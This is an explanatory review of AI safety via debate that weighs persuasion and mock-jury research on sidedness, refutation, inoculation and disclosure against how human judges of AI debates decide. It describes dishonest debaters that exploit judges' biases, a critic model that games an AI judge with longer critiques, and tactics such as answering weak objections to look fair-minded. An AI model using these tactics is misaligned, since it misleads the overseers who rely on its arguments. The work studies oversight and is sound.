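# How people judge AI debates: evidence from research on two-sided persuasion, speaking order and refutation

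## How an AI debate works and what its judge has to do

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winning answer. Developers then train the systems on these verdicts, so each learns to argue in whatever way wins. This training produces truthful systems only if true answers tend to win, so the method depends on how people respond to arguments. Psychologists, legal scholars and argumentation theorists were studying this long before anyone proposed AI debate.

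Suppose two AI systems debate whether Los Angeles or Reno, Nevada, is further west. The experimenters assign the true answer, Reno, to one system, called the honest debater, and Los Angeles to the other, the dishonest debater. The judge has no map and, like many people, leans towards Los Angeles before the debate starts.

In the first round, the dishonest debater says that Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast, while Reno is in the desert one state inland. The honest debater replies that the Californian coast slants south-east, so Los Angeles is at about 118 degrees west and Reno at almost 120. In the second round, the dishonest debater objects that the figure for Los Angeles is for downtown, and that the city extends miles towards the ocean. The honest debater answers that even the western city limit is short of 119 degrees. The judge cannot look up these figures, but notices that the dishonest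 debater never disputed the one for Reno, and decides that Reno is farther west.

The verdict is then turned into a score. In the simplest scheme, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and a training algorithm adjusts the systems so that moves like the winner's become more frequent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale. An AI judge voted eight times on each exchange, so a debater with six votes scored 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Like the judge, the algorithm has no map to check the answer against. If the judge had been persuaded by the ocean and the desert, the same procedure would have strengthened the dishonest debater's argument, and nothing in the training data would have shown the mistake.

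### The 2018 proposal and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate to address a limit on human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real. The first system therefore gets a reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement simple enough for the person to judge.

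In their version, both systems see the question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But experiments usually assign one side a false answer, as in the Reno example, to test whether a liar can win.

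The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The idea is that a liar has to keep a false statement consistent with every fact around it, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Their clearest example uses prime numbers. Suppose one system states how many primes there are up to some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first system then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until the two disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add up the counts and check that number.

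Irving and colleagues generalise the point with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge limited to fast computation who checks a single unopposed answer can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge, refereeing a debate between perfect players, can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never errs on the last step.

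The one full experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" had no human judge. Two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, and an image classifier judged from the six pixels they revealed between them. When the pixels were random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. This setup could not test how a human judge's prior opinions or a debater's wording affect the verdict.

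"AI safety via debate" (2018) acknowledges that human judges might cause problems. A judge may already believe the false answer and weigh every argument by whether its conclusion seems right, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. People may also find it unnatural to apply the rule that a debater wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points, which is meant to keep debates short. If the dishonest debater makes one moving point and one weak one, and the honest debater refutes the weak one, the judge should rule against the dishonest debater but may still believe the moving point. Irving and colleagues thought that courts, where experts argue before lay jurors, were a useful analogy, and that knowing when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates.

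Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these doubts into a research programme. They argued that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It would improve the answers of a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias. It would worsen the answers of a judge who welcomes confirmation and resists correction, because the best strategy against such a judge is to exploit that weakness. They suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and said that nobody knew whether people are above it.

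Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in all three roles. They specified that the debaters must be good at winning. Otherwise, honest speakers might beat unpractised liars in a laboratory and lose to practised ones later. Their informal trials showed that much can depend on the format. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never cleared up the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript chose correctly. Two debates among colleagues are weak evidence, but they suggest that a true argument can lose for reasons unrelated to its strength.

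### Where the safety case needs a good judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. It was drafted at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument requires four claims: that training has made the agent good at the debate game, that good play implies mostly honest answers, that the agent stays honest throughout deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

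The claim about good play depends on human judgment. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure that would take far too many resources to run. It lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each line of dispute. Well-trained debaters should reach the same answers without going through all of those arguments. But their answers can be no more truthful than the procedure's, and the procedure is only as good as its judges. The judges are simulated because human time is expensive, and the simulation copies the errors of the people it is modeled on.

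Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out over training, but not systematic errors, where people repeatedly err in the same direction and which debaters can learn to exploit. For evidence, they would use trial debates on questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics. They concede that success there may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and that nobody yet knows how low systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts" of the whole case.

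### Formats and measures

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for one of two answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), the adviser has a 50% chance of having the right answer and may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge reads equal amounts in both conditions. Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which an expert with no opponent learns to sound right. The comparison is harsh, since a real adviser would presumably be right more than half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and found that people's accuracy rose after a debate but not after a consultancy.

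In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's current turn. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's turn before replying, so the two sides are in unequal positions. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates and showed each one in both orders, to keep any advantage of position out of their results. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating turns. They also held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and a judge who noticed the delay could have used it as a clue.

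Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the true answer. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on a hundred debates gets about eighty of them right. Michael and colleagues encouraged calibration with a scoring rule. A judge who put probability *p* on the true answer scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for each extra round requested. A judge loses 0.32 points by putting 80% on the true answer and 2.32 points by putting 20% on it. Under this rule, judges maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

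The older literature instead reports effect sizes, which measure how large a difference or relationship is, not how sure researchers are that it exists. The common measure *d* divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores, while *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies on one question, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average is steadier than any single result, but it can hide wide disagreement between studies, and it keeps any faults they share.

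### Moving a judge, and moving a judge toward the truth

Persuasion researchers mostly study what moves an audience, but a judge in an AI debate has to be moved toward the true answer. A technique can have a large effect on what people believe without making their judgments any more accurate.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. When both sides write plainly, the honest debater wins 60% of debates, so judge accuracy is 60%. Some style, such as a confident tone, raises its user's win rate by 9 percentage points. If a coin toss decides which side uses the style, accuracy is 69% in half the debates and 51% in the other half, averaging 60%. If only the dishonest debater uses it, accuracy drops to 51%, barely better than guessing. If both always use it, the advantages cancel and accuracy is 60% again. In general, accuracy in percent is 60 + 9*h* − 9*d*, where *h* and *d* are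 the shares of debates in which the honest and the dishonest debater use the style. A persuasion experiment would give the same 9-point effect in all these cases.

The 9 is close to a real figure. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic designed to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon or greater length. The researchers assigned these tactics equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 points toward whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This probably overstates the effect of an average tactic, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

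An AI can also persuade people without being accurate when it has no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for one that had always been right, a gap the researchers treat as no difference. Participants who did see the correct answers learned to trust the reliable adviser more. Debate is meant for cases where nobody has the correct answers to show.

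A technique matters in a debate to the extent that it helps one side more than the other. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. This should help the honest debater more, because the story contains more support for the true answer. A confident tone, by contrast, is equally easy for both sides to adopt.

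### What limits transfer from older research

In the standard persuasion experiment, one speaker addresses an audience and nobody replies. A message that persuades by omitting an awkward fact may fail in a debate, where an opponent can point it out. Mock jury studies, in which volunteers decide a simulated trial, are closer to a debate because prosecution and defence speak in the same session.

However, those studies seldom have a correct answer. The case is often fictional and the evidence balanced, so researchers can record which way a verdict moved but not whether it moved toward the truth. The same is true of experiments on attitudes to a tax or a product. Of the invented numbers, this work estimates the 9 and has no counterpart to the 60. Anyone applying it to debate must also judge whether the dishonest debater could use the technique just as well.

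The speakers also differ. In older experiments they typically deliver a script that a researcher wrote once, whereas an AI debater in training makes many attempts against a judge and keeps what wins. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to attack another system's solutions to mathematics problems, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because their AI judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a related danger with human judges. They may be wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could still steer their disputes into that fraction. An average effect measured on ordinary messages is therefore a weak guide to what a system trained against the judge could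 achieve.

Training also makes the honest debater better at arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) ranked AI debaters by how often they won and found that AI judges were more accurate when the debaters on both sides ranked higher. This result would be expected if skill in arguing helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one, at least for those judges and the reading-comprehension questions they faced.

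## Mentioning and answering the other side's arguments

A debater often knows the weak points of its case before the opponent speaks, and can either raise them itself or leave them for the opponent to find. Persuasion researchers have compared these choices since the 1940s, and they sort messages into three kinds. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its own position. A refutational two-sided message also states opposing arguments and answers them. A nonrefutational two-sided message mentions opposing arguments without answering them.

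The dishonest debater in the Reno example could open in any of these ways. It could say only that Los Angeles is on the Pacific and Reno is in the desert. It could add the objection that the Californian coast slants south-east, without answering it. Or it could mention the slant and claim that it is far too slight to make up for the width of a whole state. That claim is false, but a judge without a map cannot tell. Researchers class a message as refutational if the speaker tries to answer the objection, whether or not the answer is correct.

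### The wartime experiment

In early 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers expected a quick end to the war, and ordered programmes to convince them that much of the fighting was still to come. The producers disagreed about whether to mention the reasons for optimism. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who were doing research for the War Department, tested the question in an experiment. Schramm (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprints their account.

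They used two recordings of a radio commentator, who concluded in both that the war against Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. The one-sided version was fifteen minutes long and described the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of the army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided version contained the same material plus four minutes on American naval victories, Japanese shipping losses and other grounds for hope. It did not rebut these points individually, so it was closer to a nonrefutational message, although its overall argument was that the war would be long despite them.

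The soldiers first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. The following week, eight platoons heard one version at their regular orientation meeting, eight heard the other, and eight, the control group, heard neither. All of them then answered a second questionnaire, which they believed was about the quality of the meetings. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two sets of answers by details such as his date of birth. This left 214 men for each version and 197 in the control group.

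The researchers counted a man as persuaded if his estimate of the war's length rose by at least half a year. They subtracted the men whose estimates fell by at least that much, and then subtracted the net change in the control group. By this measure, each programme persuaded roughly 40% of its audience, but the two versions were effective with different kinds of men.

| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
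|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Expected a war of two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Did not finish high school | 46% | 31% |
| Finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two-sided programme did better with men who disagreed with the commentator and with men who had finished school. Hovland and colleagues had expected men who disagreed to silently rehearse their own arguments during a one-sided talk and resent the omission. The largest gap in the table, 52% against 23%, is the least reliable because only about one man in four had expected a long war, which left some fifty men per programme. The researchers also assigned whole platoons to a programme, and men who live together discuss the news, so the 625 participants provided fewer than 625 independent observations.

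Japan surrendered in August 1945, three months after Germany, so the men who had expected a short war were right. Both programmes moved many of them towards the wrong answer, and the two-sided programme did so more effectively. The commentator could not have known about the atomic bomb, and the experiment was not designed to measure accuracy. But if these soldiers had been judging a debate about the length of the war, the two-sided programme would have led to more wrong verdicts.

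### Answering an objection and merely mentioning it

Based on these results, Cohen (1964) advised in *The Communication* that speakers find out how educated their audience is and what it already believes before choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided message. But when Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled the available studies in 1999, he found that neither education nor initial opinion made much difference to which kind of message worked better. Whether the speaker answered the objections mattered more.

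Sally Jackson and Mike Allen had already proposed this in a 1987 meta-analysis. They ranked refutational two-sided messages first, one-sided messages second and nonrefutational two-sided messages last. Allen and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, then tested the ranking in new experiments with 17 messages and found the same order across the set. Using many messages is important because the result from a single pair may reflect some peculiarity of the wording. Allen's larger 1991 meta-analysis also supported the ranking.

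*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises O'Keefe's meta-analysis of 107 studies with about 20,000 participants. In 42 studies, messages that mentioned and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive on average than one-sided messages (average *r* = 0.08). In 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive on average than one-sided messages (average *r* = −0.05).

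To picture these correlations as verdicts, suppose listeners vote yes or no and half of them vote yes overall. An *r* of 0.08 then means that 54% of those who heard the refutational message vote yes, against 46% of those who heard the one-sided message. An *r* of −0.05 means 47.5% against 52.5%. Persuasion researchers call such effects small, but a shift of 8 points could decide many close debates. It is similar to the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured for tactics built to exploit judges' biases, though the comparison is loose because most of the older studies measured attitudes on a scale.

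Advertising is an exception. O'Keefe found that advertisements which admitted a drawback without answering it were about as persuasive as one-sided ones and seemed more credible. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided advertisements seemed more novel and more credible than one-sided ones, provoked fewer negative thoughts, and led to better opinions of the brand and stronger intentions to buy it.

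### Does candour make a speaker more believable?

The oldest explanation for the advantage of two-sided messages is discounting. A listener who notices that a speaker has left out obvious objections may suspect bias and discount the rest of what the speaker says. Mentioning the objections removes this suspicion. Some early evidence fits this explanation. Cohen describes a 1955 study in which Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky found that listeners changed their opinions more when they had fewer and weaker discounting reactions, and that leaving out well-known facts on the other side weakened a message.

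However, the responses of the soldiers in 1945 did not fit this account. Those who heard about both American advantages and Japanese strengths did not, on the whole, rate the programme's coverage of the facts as more complete. The average results are a more serious problem. If candour alone made speakers persuasive, they should also benefit from admitting an objection without answering it, but outside advertising, doing so makes them less persuasive on average.

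A simpler explanation is that a nonrefutational message gives some listeners a reason to disagree that they had not thought of before. A refutational message gives them the same reason, but also a reason to dismiss it. Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky's other finding, that facts for the other side reduced opinion change when the listeners had not known them, supports this explanation. If the audience already has an objection in mind, mentioning it does little harm to the speaker's case, and answering it may remove a real obstacle to persuasion.

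Credibility probably still contributes in some settings, such as advertising. Buyers expect advertisers to exaggerate, so admitting a drawback makes an advertiser seem more honest than they assumed. The drawback is also usually minor. In a 1994 review of two-sided advertising, Crowley and Hoyer argued that refutation matters more when the admitted weakness concerns something buyers care about.

The judge of an AI debate, like a buyer reading an advertisement, knows that the speaker is trying to persuade, so an admission may make a debater seem unusually frank. But few points in a debate are as minor as the drawbacks mentioned in advertisements. An opponent can build the next speech on any admission left unanswered, whereas a rival company rarely gets to reply within the same advertisement.

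### A small average with a wide spread

The averages give a clear ranking, but they poorly predict the effect of any particular message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices a speaker might make, such as telling a story, using humour or stating the conclusion outright. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The typical choice had an average *r* of about 0.10, which the paper compares to a difference of three points on an IQ scale.

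The figure measures how much two versions of a message differ in persuasiveness, not how persuasive either one is. Both versions may persuade most of their audience and still barely differ. The figure may also be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference.

To show how much results vary, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice. This is the range in which the effect should fall if someone runs another similar study, and it is usually much wider than a 95% confidence interval, which gives the plausible range for the average effect. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, which means that the version that is better on average will sometimes be the worse one.

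The average *r* for one-sided versus two-sided messages, with both kinds of two-sided message pooled, was −0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.030 and a prediction interval from −0.277 to 0.273. In the yes-or-no example, this means that the choice makes almost no difference on average. But given the prediction interval, a two-sided message on the next topic might win 64% of votes against 36% for the one-sided version, or lose by the same margin.

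The average is close to zero partly because the pool mixes refutational messages, which help, with nonrefutational ones, which hurt. The width of the interval implies that true effects vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the gap between the two kinds of message (0.08 against −0.05) accounts for only about a fifth of that variance. If the remaining spread is the same for both kinds and follows a bell curve, a refutational message should be more persuasive than a one-sided one in about three new cases out of four, and less persuasive in the fourth. This rough calculation shows how much confidence the ranking deserves when applied to a single debate.

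Researchers hoped that the variation would shrink once they accounted for the audience and the topic. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested this in every meta-analysis with enough studies. Even when they specified two such conditions together, 211 of 214 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. They acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet, and that most of those tested were the ones that are easy to code from a published report. Many of the original experiments were also too small. The median study had 161 participants, while a reliable test of an effect of 0.10 needs about 780.

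For AI debate, the spread of the effects may matter more than their average. An average of zero is little help to a human speechwriter who wants a general rule, but an AI system can learn in training which form works better on which topics. With a standard deviation of 0.14, a debater that always picked the better form would gain an average *r* of about 0.11 over using the other form. That is as large as the typical effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. No real debater would choose perfectly, so its gain would be smaller.

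### Speaking before the attack arrives

A debate judge also hears the opponent, so experiments in which a second message attacks the first are closer to the judge's situation.

Lumsdaine and Janis published the best-known early example in 1953. They gave high-school students a one-sided or a two-sided message arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half the students in each group heard a message for the opposite view, which, as Cohen explains, elaborated the objections that the two-sided message had already mentioned and added some new material. Among students who heard no opposing message, the two versions worked about equally well, with a net 64% moving towards the speaker's view after the one-sided message and 69% after the two-sided one. Among students who did hear the opposing message, the net share was only 2% for the one-sided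 group, compared with 61% for the two-sided group.

This difference is far larger than any average in O'Keefe's meta-analysis, and it suggests that the benefit of raising objections may appear only once somebody else raises them too. But it comes from one experiment on one topic. Cohen also reports another explanation, from the social psychologist Leon Festinger. The two-sided message may have made the topic seem controversial, so that students discussed it during the week, and their friends' agreement may have protected their opinions.

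The speaker's forecast in this experiment was also wrong, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The two-sided format had helped the students who resisted the second message hold on to that forecast.

William McGuire developed the idea into inoculation theory, named after vaccination. According to the theory, people who meet a weakened attack on a belief, together with an answer to it, can better resist a stronger attack later. McGuire (1961) worked with cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear them disputed, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, and avoid arguments against truisms almost completely, so they are confident in truisms but unpractised at defending them. He predicted that more supporting arguments would do little to protect such a belief on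 their own, but would add to the protection when combined with answers to objections.

In an experiment published the same year, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared the two kinds of defence, measuring belief on a 15-point scale. Belief averaged 12.62 among people whose beliefs were not attacked and 6.64 among those who met an attack without any prior defence. After an attack, it averaged 7.39 among people who had first read supporting arguments and 10.33 among those who had first read objections with refutations. The refutations therefore prevented about three-fifths of the drop, and the supporting arguments about an eighth.

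John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in 2010. People who had received an inoculation message resisted a later attack better than people who had received no message (average *d* = 0.43) or only supporting arguments (*d* = 0.22). It made no reliable difference whether the attack used the objections that the inoculation message had refuted or new ones. Inoculation therefore seems to give people some general resistance as well as answers to specific objections.

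A debate judge who has become more ready to dismiss objections in general may dismiss a sound one. Inoculation research cannot show how often this happens, because it measures success by how much of the original belief survives. Its results are also most relevant to a judge who already holds a view, such as the common but mistaken belief that Los Angeles is further west than Reno. A dishonest debater could defend that belief with the same method McGuire used to defend people's belief in toothbrushing.

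### Disclosing the damaging fact first

Trial lawyers face the same choice with damaging facts. If a client has a criminal record and the other side knows about it, the client's lawyer can tell the jury first, which lawyers call stealing thunder, or wait for the opponent to reveal it. Some think stealing thunder needlessly helps the opponent, while others think it shows confidence and makes the lawyer more believable.

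Mock jury studies test this with three versions of a trial. In one, the damaging fact never appears; in another, the opposing side reveals it; and in the third, the side it hurts reveals it first. Comparing the first two versions shows how much harm the fact does, and the third shows how much of that harm early disclosure prevents. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle ran experiments of this kind with a criminal and a civil case in 1993. In both, jurors gave the fact less weight when the side it hurt had disclosed it. Analysis of the civil case suggested that disclosure worked by making that side more credible, a process that studies of one-sided and two-sided messages had only partly supported.

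In 2003 Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that the lawyer gained the advantage by disclosing the fact, even without playing it down. But the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had used this tactic on them. The result fits better with an effect on trust, which jurors withdraw when they see the disclosure as a manoeuvre. If they had simply decided that the fact was unimportant, a remark about tactics should not have changed their minds.

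The fact in these trials was true, and it was relevant or at least damaging. Whether jurors should have given it less weight depends on the case. A previous conviction may prejudice them unfairly, in which case discounting it improves the verdict. But a flaw in a product may be something they should weigh fully.

### What carries over to a debate

No published experiment with human judges of AI debates has varied whether a debater mentions the other side's arguments. Any conclusion about how this affects those judges has to come from comparing their situation with those in the older studies.

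The main difference is that a debate judge will probably hear the objections anyway, so mentioning them should do a debater less harm than it does a speaker with no opponent. A nonrefutational message, which mentions objections without answering them, seems to do badly because it tells the audience something it would not otherwise have considered. In a debate, a capable opponent would raise those objections within a round or two. When both debaters are copies of one model, each can also predict the other's objections fairly well, so a debater reveals less by raising them first. However, under a tight word limit, answering an objection that the opponent would never have raised wastes space.

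It is less clear whether answering the other side's arguments in advance would still help in an AI debate. In Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment, the opposing message came a week later and did not respond to the first message. An AI debater reads the opponent's answer and can attack it directly. If the dishonest debater says that the coast's slant is too slight to matter, the honest debater can give the longitudes of both cities, and the dishonest debater then has one more false statement to defend. How such a reply affects the judge is a separate question, but the possibility of one makes the large effect found in 1953 an unreliable guide to what would happen in a debate.

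Stealing thunder is a closer match to AI debate, since both sides in a trial speak to the same jurors in one session. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, a verified quotation from a story the judge could not read was very similar to a damaging fact in a trial. A debater who expects the opponent to quote an awkward passage can quote it first. The opponent can then tell the judge that this was a tactic, as the opposing lawyer did in the experiment by Dolnik and colleagues, and always has a motive to do so. But a dishonest debater can make the same accusation against an honest debater whose disclosure was sincere, and the judge may find it hard to tell a sincere disclosure from a tactical one.

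Early disclosure could even favour the dishonest side. It makes damaging evidence less harmful, so it most helps the debater with the most damaging evidence against them, usually the one defending the false answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two damaging facts count against the honest debater and five against the dishonest one. Each fact lowers a debater's chance of winning by 4 percentage points if the opponent reveals it, but by only 2 if the debater does. If both debaters disclose everything themselves instead of leaving it to their opponents, the honest one recovers 4 points and the dishonest one 10, so judge accuracy falls by 6 points.

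Refutation may instead favor the honest debater. Both sides can answer objections in advance, but the honest debater has more true answers, and a false answer gives the opponent another statement to attack. This reasoning takes Irving and colleagues' premise, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and applies it to a debater's own opening speech. It assumes that the judge can see which answers fail. A dishonest debater also chooses which objections to raise, and may answer three weak ones thoroughly to look fair-minded while leaving out the one that decides the question. The honest debater then has to make sure the judge notices the omission.

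Like the speaker in O'Keefe's 42 studies, the single adviser in a consultancy has no opponent. An adviser assigned the false answer can therefore state each objection and dismiss it without a reply, so the average advantage of refutation should transfer more directly to consultancy than to debate. If researchers comparing the two methods tell their advisers to give only supporting arguments, or use advisers with little skill at anticipating doubts, consultancy may look safer than it would be with a system trained to persuade.

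The earlier formula for judge accuracy assumed that a technique helps both sides equally. For refutation, the formula needs a separate number for each side. Suppose that answering objections in advance raises the honest debater's chance of winning by *a* points and the dishonest debater's by *b* points. If training teaches both to do it all the time, and the effects add, accuracy changes by *a* − *b*. O'Keefe's average of 0.08 gives some indication of the typical size of such effects, but not of the difference between *a* and *b*.

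Researchers could measure the difference directly by running debates on questions with known answers. Both debaters would open with one-sided speeches in half of the debates and with refutational speeches in the other half, and the researchers would compare judges' accuracy. If refutation raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, they would need about 2,000 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, over five times as many as Liu and colleagues collected. Those verdicts would have to cover many different questions, because the effect of sidedness varies so much between topics that 2,000 verdicts on a single detective story would mostly measure what works for that story.

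## What a live opponent's rebuttal does for the judge

A speaker who answers objections in advance chooses which ones to raise, while an opponent attacks the weakest point it can find. This is the main reason to expect a debate to inform a judge better than a single adviser would. In the Reno debate, the dishonest debater says that Los Angeles extends miles towards the ocean, and the honest debater replies that even the western city limit does not reach 119 degrees west.

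This reply improves the verdict only if four steps succeed. The honest debater has to find the flaw in the claim and then state it. The judge has to understand the reply and then lower their confidence in that claim, and no other, by the right amount. The debater may not know where the city limit is, or may know but use the turn for something else. The judge may not realise that a higher number of degrees means further west. Even a judge who understands the reply may still lean towards Los Angeles because of the ocean, or may overreact and stop believing any of the figures, including the correct one for Reno. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

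The dishonest debater also gets to reply, and it can make up a flaw instead of finding a real one. A judge who gives real and invented flaws the same weight will respond to rebuttals without becoming any more accurate. To find out whether rebuttal helps, researchers therefore have to compare how judges respond to attacks on weak claims and on sound ones.

### Opposing experts in court

Courts rely on the same four steps. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to screen scientific evidence, but also expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose weak science that got past them. But a lawyer has to recognise a flawed study to expose it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a researcher in this field asks whether attorneys know enough about good science to cross-examine an expert on flawed research, or to see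 that they need an expert of their own. Mock jury studies usually avoid this difficulty because the researchers write the rebuttal themselves, so the studies test the two steps that take place in the juror's mind.

Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied both the quality of this expert's methods and the reply to the testimony. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read standard testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution, and some read testimony from an opposing expert who specifically addressed the first expert's methods.

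This design lets researchers distinguish sensitivity from general scepticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurors who hear no opposing expert rate their trust in a sound expert at 70 out of 100 and in a flawed one at 60. If the ratings after a rebuttal are 70 and 35, jurors have become more sensitive to the flaw. If they are 50 and 40, jurors trust both experts less but distinguish between them no better than before. An experiment with only the flawed expert would show a drop in both cases, so researchers might mistake general scepticism for sensitivity.

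Levett and Kovera found that jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert became more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at noticing the flaws in the first expert's methods. They also convicted more often, whether or not the opposing expert, who testified for the prosecution, had discussed those methods.

In that trial, doubt about experts hurt the defence, which had called the first expert. In an AI debate, both speakers are in the experts' position. A judge who comes to distrust both has little to rely on except a prior opinion, which in the Reno example favours Los Angeles.

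A later mock jury study, *Individual versus group decision making*, reached a different conclusion. It defined an accurate verdict as one in line with the expert whose research was better, which let the researchers measure accuracy, as most jury studies cannot. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker research made jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality, partly by making their deliberation more productive. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, and the study suggests that some found no benefit because their jurors did not deliberate. The judge of an AI debate usually decides alone, so those experiments are the closer match.

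Cross-examination may also undo testimony that should have counted. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony. Other researchers object that mock trials of other kinds have not shown this reversal, that the cross-examination went further than a real court would allow, and that the participants did not deliberate.

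Jurors can recognise which evidence is better and still not reflect that in their verdicts. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger and more credible than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently differ in proportion. A debate judge may similarly agree that a rebuttal was good and then give it too little weight in the verdict.

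### Reading-comprehension debates with human judges

Experiments on AI debate can measure accuracy more easily because researchers can choose questions with known answers. The main series with human judges used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The first two experiments found no benefit from debate.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had ninety seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the story, quotations and arguments. Workers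 were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations, so adding the arguments did not help.

In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments. The arguments' writers had worked independently, so neither argument responded to the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need a second turn to be useful.

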